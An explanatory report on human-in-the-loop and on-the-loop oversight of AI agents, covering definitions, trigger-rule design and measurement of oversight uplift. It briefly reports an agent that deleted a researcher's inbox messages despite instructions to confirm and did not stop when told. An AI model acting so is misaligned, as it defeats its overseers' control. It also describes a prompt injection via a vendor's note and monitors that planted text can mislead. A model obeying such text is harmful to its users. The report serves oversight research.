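# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI agents, and how to test an oversight rule

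## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. Most current agents combine a language model with ordinary software that passes the model's outputs to tools, returns the results to the model and limits what the agent can access. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls this software the harness and includes approval steps, monitoring and user controls among its parts. A company can therefore change how people oversee an agent without changing the model.

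People oversee agents in two main ways. With a human in the loop, an action cannot take effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by default, and a person watches and can stop, change or override what it does. This report calls the person in either role the reviewer. In both arrangements, a rule determines when the reviewer gets involved, such as before every payment or only when an amount looks odd. Researchers have begun to test whether such rules improve results. To interpret those tests properly, readers need to know which arrangement the researchers used.

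Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and sends payment instructions to the bank. A fraudster emails an invoice that copies a real supplier's layout but lists a new account number, and the agent accepts it as genuine.

Approval and supervision differ in what happens when the clerk does nothing. Under approval, the agent prepares the payment and shows the clerk the payee, amount and account. No money moves until the clerk clicks to approve it. If the clerk is at lunch, the fraudulent invoice goes unpaid, but so do the forty honest ones queued behind it. Under supervision, the agent sends the payment, perhaps after a short hold, while the clerk watches a running list and can press a button to freeze a payment. The fraudster gets the money if the clerk is at lunch. An attentive clerk might catch the false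 account number under either arrangement.

### Where the words come from

The ideas are older than language models and come from several fields. In the 1970s, engineers used the term *supervisory control* for a setup in which a machine with its own sensors and computer ran by itself for short periods while a person monitored it and occasionally took over or reprogrammed it. Remote-controlled arms for undersea work were an early example.

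In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods traced the managerial idea behind this to writers on factory management such as Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted managers to receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had already pointed out the exceptions. Supervisory-control researchers later put a computer in the assistant's place. By the 1990s planners wanted a similar arrangement for air traffic control, in which pilots would choose their own routes and the controller would step in only when something went wrong. In aviation, approval is called *management by consent* and supervision is called *management by exception*.

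The words "in" and "on" have an especially long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three classes. An in-the-loop weapon can pick targets and fire only when a person commands it. An on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, under an operator who can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The US Air Force, which the organisation quotes, already expected people to move from the first position to the second, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". (The Pentagon's own directive spoke instead of "semi-autonomous" systems, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted.)

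In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) find that today's "human in the loop" combines meanings from three fields. In aviation, the term refers to an operator who must prevent unintended harm, and in weapons, to a person who authorises consequential actions. Machine learning added a third meaning, in which the person's responses are used for further training.

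Writers now use "human in the loop" for quite different arrangements. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies it to systems in which the AI makes most decisions and involves a person selectively, which is closer to what people in the weapons debate call "on the loop".

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, blame the spatial picture for the muddle. Computer scientists say "in the loop" of an annotator who labels examples whenever a learning system asks, and also of a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring algorithm, though the two have very different influence on what comes out. Baum and Laux propose to define the roles by what the person causes. For a decision process P and a person H:

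- **In the loop:** H is in the loop if and only if no way of running P can effectively produce an output without H's contribution.
- **On the loop:** H is on the loop if and only if every default run of P effectively produces an output, and there is also a possible run in which H intervenes and so prevents, modifies or overrides either that output or P itself.

An "output" can be anything P produces, including something that triggers an action, so for an agent P might be making a payment. A default run is what happens when nobody outside the process steps in. "Effectively" means that the output takes effect, which a payment instruction sitting in a queue has not done. Both definitions also include the phrase "and if, then because", which means that the person must count as in or on the loop because of the causal relation.

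Baum and Laux call the in-the-loop role constitutive and compare it to a gate. They call the on-the-loop role corrective and compare it to a switch. A person on the loop can redirect the process, but it runs without them. A quick way to tell the roles apart is to ask whether the action would still happen if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop, and if it would, they are on the loop at most.

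This distinction divides a scale that human-factors researchers have used since the 1970s. Thomas Sheridan's levels of supervisory control, which Dekker and Woods reprint, run from a machine that offers no help to one that acts entirely by itself. The last column of the table below applies the test of the silent person to each level.

| Level | What the machine does | If the person does nothing |
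|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, or a few, or one | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8–9 | Acts, then informs the person on request, or if it decides to | The action goes ahead |
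| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

The scale orders systems by how much authority the machine has. Baum and Laux think the step from level 5 to level 6 marks a difference in kind, because the person is necessary for every output at level 5 but only for the outputs they change at level 6.

The difference is easy to miss in a single case. A clerk who refuses to approve a fraudulent payment and a clerk who vetoes one both stop the money from going out. But only the first clerk also has to approve all the other payments before they can go through.

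The difference in causal role may be small in practice, though. A diligent clerk with a week to veto each action may stop nearly everything that an approval step would stop, while a careless clerk who has to approve each action may stop nothing. Baum and Laux accept this. They hold that good oversight typically requires the right causal position, but that the person also needs the information, capacity and authority to use it.

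### When the supervisor acts

From level 7 on, the person learns of an action only after it has happened, if at all. How much a supervisor can then achieve depends on timing, and Baum and Laux distinguish three timings within the on-the-loop role.

In *synchronous* supervision, the classic form, a person monitors the system in real time and can intervene immediately, like the clerk with the freeze button.

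In *asynchronous* supervision, a person reviews what the system has done, using daily logs or weekly audits, and corrects how it will behave in future. A clerk who discovers on Friday that the agent paid a fraudster on Tuesday can change the agent's settings, but the money has already gone. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of supervision in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Over three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed logs of an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students, and each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor objected to an answer, the student had already read it. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first and used them to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

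*Anticipatory* supervision happens before the system acts. The person sets limits in advance, such as a cap on the size of a payment or a list of permitted bank accounts. Because every design choice limits later behaviour, Baum and Laux add conditions to distinguish this supervision from ordinary engineering. The limits must govern a live process and suit a particular deployment, and, most importantly, the person must be able to revise them after seeing how the system behaves. They expect anticipatory supervision to matter for agents, whose speed and scale may leave people no time to react.

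Only synchronous supervision can change the action at hand. The other two work on the process, and they fit the definition because it ends with "or P itself". Saying that someone who set a spending cap last month is now "on the loop" stretches the term a little. This matters when testing oversight, because the cap works equally well when the reviewer is asleep, so you learn nothing about the reviewer by testing the cap.

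### Hard cases

Under Baum and Laux's definitions, a clerk who approves every payment within a second without reading any of them is in the loop, because no payment goes out without the clerk's approval. A mandatory sign-off counts as human-in-the-loop oversight even when it has become routine.

If the sign-off is optional, the payment goes out with or without it. A clerk who watches carefully and lets a good payment pass has made no causal difference to that payment. Baum and Laux still think the watching matters, because the clerk would have stopped a bad payment, and they think much of effective oversight consists of this kind of readiness to intervene.

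A veto window that nobody watches is harder to classify. The on-the-loop definition requires a possible run in which the person intervenes, but it doesn't specify how likely that run must be. Human Rights Watch faced the same problem with weapons, and classified on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous when supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of the loop.

Whether an operator is "in the loop" or "on the loop" can matter little when there is almost no time to decide. The C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, is an example. A US Army publication says a human operator certifies each target, which suggests the operator is in the loop. The robotics writer Peter W. Singer describes an operator on the loop, with only a veto and half a second to use it. He adds that few are willing to challenge the machine.

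Baum and Laux similarly conclude that a driver does not meaningfully count as a synchronous supervisor of a car's emergency braking, because the braking is over too quickly. By the same reasoning, if payments are held for ten minutes but nobody is at the screen, nobody is on the loop in any useful sense. Zhu and Cai warn more generally against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

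In batch review, decisions pile up during the day and a person looks through them before release. Baum and Laux classify this as on the loop, "synchronous with latency", because the person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Elapsed time does not affect their classification.

Yet in their own example, decisions are released only after the review, which sounds like a gate. The definitions give a clear answer once the case is fully described. A clerk who reviews the day's payments is on the loop if the payments go to the bank at six o'clock whether or not the clerk has looked at them, and in the loop if they wait until the clerk has finished. In the second case, the batch is an approval step with a long queue. The classification depends on this detail, which many descriptions of real systems omit.

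A driver can also have different oversight roles for different functions of the same car. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. For braking, the driver can at most be an anticipatory supervisor, by adjusting the sensitivity beforehand.

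So the labels apply to individual decision processes, and one machine may have many. The payment agent that needs approval for every transfer may still, without asking, email suppliers, edit the company's records and choose which invoices to show the clerk. The claim that an agent has a human in the loop is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which actions need approval.

### Which form is the stronger safeguard?

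Baum and Laux conclude from their taxonomy that human oversight in the legal sense, as in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, is a form of on-the-loop control, a conclusion many practitioners would find odd.

The argument starts by defining an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to consciously monitor a system's operations and intervene where necessary, and who is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. On this view, overseeing a process means standing outside it. A person whose click the process needs in order to continue is part of it, so a person in the role of overseer is never a necessary step in the default process. Someone who approves everything without judgement is in the loop but oversees nothing, and well-organised supervision may protect people better than such approval.

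The weak step is the premise that an overseer stands outside the process. A clerk who reads every invoice carefully and refuses the bad ones seems to meet the definition of an overseer exactly, but is also a gate. Baum and Laux would reply that this clerk has two roles, which they allow, though they warn that it brings conflicts of interest and a loss of critical distance. They suggest adding a second, independent overseer at another level of the organisation, and using interfaces that show where the clerk's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The reply is consistent, but it makes the claim partly a matter of labelling, because careful approval still counts as oversight under the clerk's other role.

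People commonly treat approval as one kind of oversight, and usually as the stronger kind. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI listed both in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches as ways to achieve oversight. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, wants human approval at significant checkpoints in an agent's work, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and also recommends regular audits of the human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Nearly all the practitioners whom *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) draws on described human-in-the-loop as today's default. Many anticipated a similar move to on-the-loop, and one, speaking of the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

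The two camps are concerned about different failures. If the reviewer is absent or slow, approval is safer than any form of supervision because the money stays in the account, which is why people choose approval for irreversible actions. If the reviewer is present but bored, approval adds little beyond a signature, and an alert supervisor with fewer cases to examine may catch more errors. Which failure is more common with agents is an empirical question. Baum and Laux's argument is conceptual and the practitioners were reporting habits and expectations, so neither shows how many errors each form catches.

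### What each form costs

Approval takes time on every action, good or bad. If the clerk needs one minute per payment, two hundred payments take three hours and twenty minutes, and for most of that time the agent's speed doesn't help. The time spent on approval grows with the length of the task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action in a long agent task "impossible by construction", and the Singapore Consensus also describes it as impossible as chains of actions grow longer and more complex.

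Many agents do stop to ask for approval, so that claim is too strong if taken literally. But Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. An approval step can therefore keep taking up users' time after it has stopped catching errors.

Supervision avoids the waiting, and its drawbacks appear mainly in runs that go wrong. Suppose the agent makes one payment a minute and begins to misread a currency. If the clerk notices after forty-five minutes, forty-five payments have gone out. The number of actions taken before anyone notices is the agent's rate of action multiplied by the delay, so a faster agent can do more damage in the same time.

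Supervising on the loop doesn't save the reviewer much effort either. The supervisor has to stay vigilant over a process they aren't actively shaping, which Baum and Laux think may make effective oversight harder than it is in the loop. The supervisor also needs some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

Even an alert supervisor faces a hard choice about when to step in. Dekker and Woods asked working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers to resolve invented future incidents under the proposed free-routing rules. Intervening early appealed to the controllers, but it was hard to justify because it reduced the flow of traffic, and hard to carry out because it added to their workload. If they waited, they had to take over in the middle of a situation that might already be deteriorating.

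The paper cites a 1976 report that described supervisors at newly automated steel plants who could barely see what the process was doing. They did not know how their actions would interact with the machine's automatic corrections, and they often let anomalies escalate.

Some writers use "over the loop" to mean reviewing only aggregate results, which takes even less effort but finds harm to individuals even later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends layering oversight according to the stakes, so that people approve actions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and monitor the rest. For the payment agent, the clerk might approve any transfer to a new account and only monitor the others.

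### Uplift

Whether an oversight rule is worth having depends on its *uplift*, which is the average outcome with the rule minus the average outcome without it, on a stated measure and the same kind of tasks. Suppose the payment agent handles 970 of every 1,000 invoices correctly on its own, and 985 when a clerk has to approve each transfer. The uplift is 15 invoices per thousand, or 1.5 percentage points. The same rule can do harm on a different measure. If the share of suppliers paid on time falls from 99% to 94%, the uplift on punctuality is −5 percentage points. Counting the bad payments the clerk stopped would not give either figure, because the count doesn't account for genuine invoices the clerk wrongly refused or errors the bank or supplier would have corrected anyway.

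## The design choices in a rule that triggers intervention

"A clerk approves the payments" could describe many different rules, because the company still has to decide which payments the clerk sees, what the screen shows and what happens when the clerk is away. Strictly speaking, a trigger rule only determines when the agent pauses, the reviewer gets an alert or an intervention happens. The intervention is the action that follows, such as stopping the run, undoing a step or handing the task to a person. A test of uplift measures the combined effect of all these choices, so the details of each can affect the result.

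Researchers divide the design of an intervention rule into different sets of choices. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* has the designer decide when the system calls a person, whom it calls, what that person may do and through which channel. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of 21 deployed agent systems. They compared the systems on six features, including what triggers a prompt, how the user can respond and how the product tries to limit fatigue. The table below uses a slightly longer list to write out one possible rule for the payment agent.

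| Choice | An invented rule for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Signal | Whether the account is new, and the amount |
| How often it checks | Before every payment |
| Threshold | Any new account, or any amount over $5,000 |
| Who gets the request | The clerk who deals with that supplier |
| What they see | The invoice beside the supplier's last three |
| What they may do | Approve, refuse or correct the details |
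| If nobody answers | Hold the payment, and try a second clerk after four hours |
| Limit on requests | Forty a day, after which flagged payments wait until morning |
| When control returns | After the decision, which covers that payment only |

### The signal

The simplest signal is the type of action. A rule such as "ask before any payment" requires no judgement about the particular payment, so a deceptive invoice can't get around it. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), policy should define which actions are high-impact and tie them to specific tools, because a model would otherwise have to guess from the wording of a request. If the category is too broad, the clerk has to approve trivial actions, and if it is too narrow, the agent can use an unlisted tool to get the same result as a listed one.

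A rule that bans a category of tools also depends on sorting the tools correctly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model label 120 tools by what they could do, such as spend, send or delete, and then simulated a ban on each category. The ban missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have. When Yan sent the model's low-confidence cases to the user, the misses fell to 11% and the needless interruptions rose to 7%.

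A rule can also trigger intervention based on an action's consequences. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding what to automate, since an error that someone can undo does no lasting damage. The amount of money at stake is easier to measure, but a fraudster can split one invoice for $50,000 into eleven that each fall below a $5,000 limit. If the company lowers the limit to catch them, a clerk also has to approve small, routine purchases.

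These signals can all miss a violation that spans several actions if they are based on one action at a time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all pass inspection, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

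Other signals concern how well the agent is doing. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. *A2H* (2026) adds a trigger for an agent that keeps repeating itself or has used too many steps. When conditions are joined with "or", each new one can only add interruptions.

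A rule that triggers when the agent is uncertain tends to miss confident mistakes. The agent that took the fraudulent invoice for a real one might have been 99% sure. Even when a run is correctly predicted to fail, stepping in may not save it. How much stepping in would help is a separate quantity, called the intervention value.

A detector of unusual behaviour might catch the new account number without a specific rule about account numbers. It would also flag every honest supplier who changes banks, and it would miss an error the agent makes every day, because that error looks normal. A reviewer using their own judgement can consider things no rule mentions, such as a phone call from the supplier that morning, but only while paying attention.

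### How often the rule checks

Some reasons to stop, such as a missing detail in the request, are visible before the agent acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) separates these from reasons that emerge only as the agent works. A rule that checks only at the start can't detect the later ones.

Checking after every step is tedious, but if the user checks only at the end, an early error can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice of when to check as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people supervise agents and found that most looked at the result, then searched for the first wrong step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

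The model adds up the expected time for each possible gap between checks. A longer gap means fewer checks, but also a higher chance of an error, more steps to search and more work to redo. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. In one five-step example, the agent gets the steps right with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each check, search or repeated step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the best plan is to check after steps 2 and 3 and then run the last two steps without a check between them.

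Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents. Scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The experiment didn't include a check after every step. The model also covers only time, and it applies only if the agent can redo a bad step. This condition suits image editing, but a payment to a fraudster needs a check before it goes out, even if the next scheduled check is later.

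### The threshold

A rule that reads a number also needs a cut-off. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best one for a simple case. Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right, *c* the cost of a review and *w* the cost of a wrong action. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average and asking costs *c*, so the agent should ask whenever

*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*.

If a review takes $2 of the clerk's time and a wrong payment costs $200, the agent should ask for a review whenever it is less than 99% likely to be right. If a wrong payment costs only $8, the cut-off is 75%. A higher cut-off adds reviews that cost more than they save on average, while a lower one lets through errors that would have cost less to prevent.

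The formula holds only if the reviewer is always right. If the clerk catches only a share *r* of the errors, the cut-off becomes 1 − *c*/(*rw*). In the $8 case, the cut-off is about 58% if the clerk catches 60% of errors, and asking never saves money if the clerk catches a quarter or less. A company that overestimates its reviewers can still set the wrong cut-off even if it knows its costs exactly.

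Often nobody sets the threshold, and when the agent asks for help depends on the underlying model's tendencies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this tendency in eight models from four families. They asked each model to make yes-or-no predictions about real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each case included a hint stating how often a simple statistical rule was right about cases of that kind. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. From the responses, the researchers estimated the accuracy level at which each model would escalate half the time. They call this the model's implicit threshold, and a model with a higher threshold escalates more often.

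The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. (A threshold above 100% comes from extending a fitted straight line, on which the model escalates more than half the time even when the hint indicates certainty.) Neither architecture nor scale predicted the threshold. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models escalated more readily than the smaller, with thresholds of 81% and 56%, but GPT-5-nano escalated more readily than the larger GPT-5-mini, with thresholds of 91% and 53%.

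Eight models are too few to rule out a pattern, and none of them is at today's frontier. But the result shows that switching to another model in the same family can move a company's threshold by as much as 38 points. The prompts in this part of the study didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself, but a company would inherit its model's default without having chosen it.

The agent also needs a realistic view of its own accuracy. The researchers removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its accuracy from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. An agent that overrates its accuracy by ten points behaves as if its threshold were ten points lower. But overconfidence didn't reliably lead models to act without escalating, since Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident and still escalated most of the time.

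Instructions helped some models. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer cost four times as much as a review, the share of its choices that matched the 75% cut-off rose only from 62% to 64%. Also giving it time to reason raised the share to 79%. With both changes, GPT-5-mini's share rose from 65% to 87%.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked cost calculations raised its score to nearly 100%, even on a kind of task that was not in its training. But these calculations used the accuracy stated in the hint, which an agent at work rarely gets. Without a hint, the model made up a figure, and its score at the four-to-one cost ratio fell to between 48% and 68%. The fine-tuned model had learned to apply the formula, which is easier than estimating the accuracy.

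### Who fires the rule

An agent that triggers the rule itself may have information that nobody else has, such as that it guessed a blurred digit on an invoice. But whatever makes the agent act badly can also keep it from asking. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, therefore write the human checkpoints into the application's specification and have software outside the agent enforce them.

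A separate monitor can examine every action at machine speed. Hossain and colleagues built one that records where each file came from and never relies on the agent's own account. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when they let it block actions, the share of attacks that had an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. But a monitor needs access to the relevant events, and one that is itself a language model may be misled by the same planted text as the agent, a problem Wang and colleagues call a circular dependency.

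If only the person can trigger an intervention, it depends on when they check the agent. Six of the eight people Zhou and colleagues interviewed said that even though they could take over, they were unsure when to check. Agents can also stop themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pauses to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This comparison doesn't show which stops were needed.

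### From the alert to the decision

The designer must choose who receives the request when the rule fires. A junior clerk may be free but lack the knowledge or authority to refuse a payment, while a finance director has both but becomes a bottleneck. Calling two people isn't necessarily safer, because responsibility may become diffuse between them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) identifies this risk in its analysis of a hiring system with two designated overseers.

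The reviewer can see too little or too much. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests on one of four screens. Half of the requests were harmful, a far higher share than most reviewers would see at work.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
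| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The gain from organising them is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference between the last two screens runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. A clearer display can also mislead people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 people, found that a redesigned display helped them find errors faster but barely changed their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the agent with the redesigned display than with the old one.

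The reviewer's options also matter. If the only buttons are "approve" and "refuse", a clerk who spots one wrong digit has to reject a genuine invoice. Some systems let the user edit the action before approving it. The most common addition in deployed products is a way to remember the answer, such as "always allow". Wang and colleagues point out that each such click widens what the agent can do unchecked. The broadest option is to let the clerk take over completely, but the clerk may then end up doing the agent's job.

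In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the system either ends or holds an operation if nobody answers the approval request in time. If the operation went ahead instead, the approval step would only give people a window to veto it. Waiting indefinitely stalls the task, and the agent may keep spending money. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) checks whether anyone is attached to a paused agent, so that an abandoned agent can stop spending.

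Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that asking before every command leads to approval fatigue. A daily cap on requests can limit this, but the designer then has to decide what happens to requests over the cap. Suppose an agent that pays invoices can ask a person to review forty suspicious ones a day. If it pays the rest without review, a fraudster can use up the cap by sending forty odd-looking invoices first. If it holds the rest for review, honest suppliers whose invoices are in the queue also have to wait for payment.

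Finally, control has to return to the agent. If an approval isn't tied to specific details, the agent can change the account number after the clerk approves the payment. The system that Hossain and colleagues designed ties each approval to the exact details the reviewer saw and checks again if they change. Timing also matters, because an agent that resumes before anyone has fixed the cause of a mistake may repeat it, while a long delay leaves the clerk paying invoices by hand.

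### A chain from firing to remedy

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if the overseer is able to act and a workable remedy exists.

Applied to a trigger rule, this becomes a chain. The rule must fire on the harmful action, the reviewer must notice what is wrong, the reviewer must act in time, and the remedy must work. The share of harmful actions that the rule stops is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

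P(fires) × P(notices) × P(in time) × P(remedy works)

If each probability is 80%, the rule stops only 41% of the harmful actions.

A perfect trigger can therefore achieve surprisingly little. Yan had people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one version, a model chose which actions to refer to the person, and it referred all seven. Participants approved 46% of them anyway. (Some may have been welcome. Most people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.)

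The following example uses invented figures. An agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a refusal always prevents the harm.

| Rule | Harmful actions among those reviewed | Share the reviewer catches | Share caught in time | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 1,000 actions | 10 | 10% | 100% | 1 |
| Approve 50 flagged actions | 8 | 60% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Let the same 50 run while a person watches | 8 | 60% | 50% | 2.4 |
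| Approve 50 badly chosen actions | 2 | 60% | 100% | 1.2 |

When every action needs approval, the reviewer sees all 10 harmful actions but is tired and stops only one. With good flags, the reviewer never sees two of the harmful actions but stops almost five times as many. Letting flagged actions run without waiting for approval halves the benefit, because the reviewer is often too late. With bad flags, selective approval is hardly better than reviewing every action, even though the reviewer is just as careful as with good flags. At these catch rates, selective approval stops more harmful actions than reviewing everything only if more than a sixth of the harmful actions are flagged.

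The example generously assumes that the reviewer's catch rate stays at 60% throughout. About one in six of the good flags marks a harmful action, which gives the reviewer a reason to look closely. Only one in 25 of the bad flags does, and after a long run of false alarms the reviewer may well start approving actions without checking them carefully.

If the reviewer wrongly refuses one harmless action in ten, then with the good flags they refuse 4.2 harmless actions while stopping 4.8 harmful ones. If every action needs approval, they refuse 99 harmless actions while stopping one harmful one. Whether either rule has positive uplift depends on how much worse it is to allow a harmful action than to refuse a harmless one.

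## Paired runs with and without the rule

The simplest way to measure uplift is to run the same tasks twice, once with the rule and once without it, and compare the outcomes task by task. Vasudev and colleagues (February 2026) did this using a language model in place of a human reviewer. In one part of the study, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B answered the same 100 questions under each condition.

| | Succeeds with the rule | Fails with the rule | Total |
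|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the rule | 47 | 11 | 58 |
| Fails without the rule | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The 7 tasks that succeeded only with the rule are recoveries, and the 11 that succeeded only without it are disruptions. The success rate fell by four points because there were four more disruptions than recoveries. Of the 54 tasks that succeeded with the rule, 47 also succeeded without it, so someone who looked only at the runs with the rule might credit it with too many successes.

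A gap this small could easily be luck. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) compares paired runs with the exact McNemar test, which ignores the tasks that ended the same way both times and calculates how often a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. For a split of 11 to 7, that is about 48% of the time.

### Recovery, disruption and the break-even point

Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without the rule. Let *r* be the share of those failures that the rule recovers, and *d* the share of the successes that it disrupts. Recoveries then add *p·r* to the success rate. The runs that would have succeeded make up 1 − *p* of the total, so disruptions subtract (1 − *p*)·*d*:

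change in success = *p·r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

In the table, *p* is 42%, *r* is 7/42 or about 17%, and *d* is 11/58 or about 19%. The formula gives 0.07 − 0.11, the same four-point loss.

The rule breaks even when *p·r* = (1 − *p*)·*d*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*r* + *d*) = *d*, so the break-even failure rate is

*p*\* = *d*/(*r* + *d*).

With the figures above, the break-even failure rate is 53%. If an agent fails less often than this, the rule causes more failures than it fixes.

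Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on ALFWorld, a set of text games in which an agent does household chores such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. They measured *p* = 0.89, *r* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.56. Since *p* is above the break-even rate of 0.56/0.68, or 82%, the rule should help. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. If *r* and *d* stayed the same for an agent that failed only 40% of the time, the rule would lower its success rate by about 29 points.

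Within one set of paired runs, the formula is true by definition. It only becomes a prediction when someone applies *r* and *d* to a different agent or set of tasks, and there is little reason to expect them to stay the same. The Qwen agent in the table failed 42% of the time but lost four points, far fewer than 29, because its *d* was much lower than in the ALFWorld pilot.

Chance also inflates both rates. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that two runs of one agent can have nearly the same total score but different results on many tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents ten times each and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst runs. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness.

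Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding at every task, and a researcher runs it twice without a rule. About 90% of the first run's successes will fail the second time, and about 10% of its failures will succeed. The formula correctly gives a change of zero for this agent. But with the same values, *r* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9, it predicts a 50-point loss for an agent that fails 40% of the time, even though no rule was applied. Some of the 56% disruption rate in the ALFWorld pilot may likewise come from lucky successes that would have failed on a second attempt even without the rule. Researchers can check by running the agent twice without the rule and counting how many outcomes change.

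### An accurate predictor that made agents worse

In the main study, a small 0.6-billion-parameter model estimated how likely the agent's current action was to lead to failure. If the estimate passed a threshold, normally 60%, the system either undid the step or added a warning to reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tried both interventions with and without calibration, an adjustment meant to match the predicted probabilities to actual failure rates.

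The experiments used agents built on three models. The tasks were 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article; 30 from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants; and 202 ALFWorld games. Each agent attempted each task three times per condition.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without the rule | Success with the rule, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
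| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.0% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
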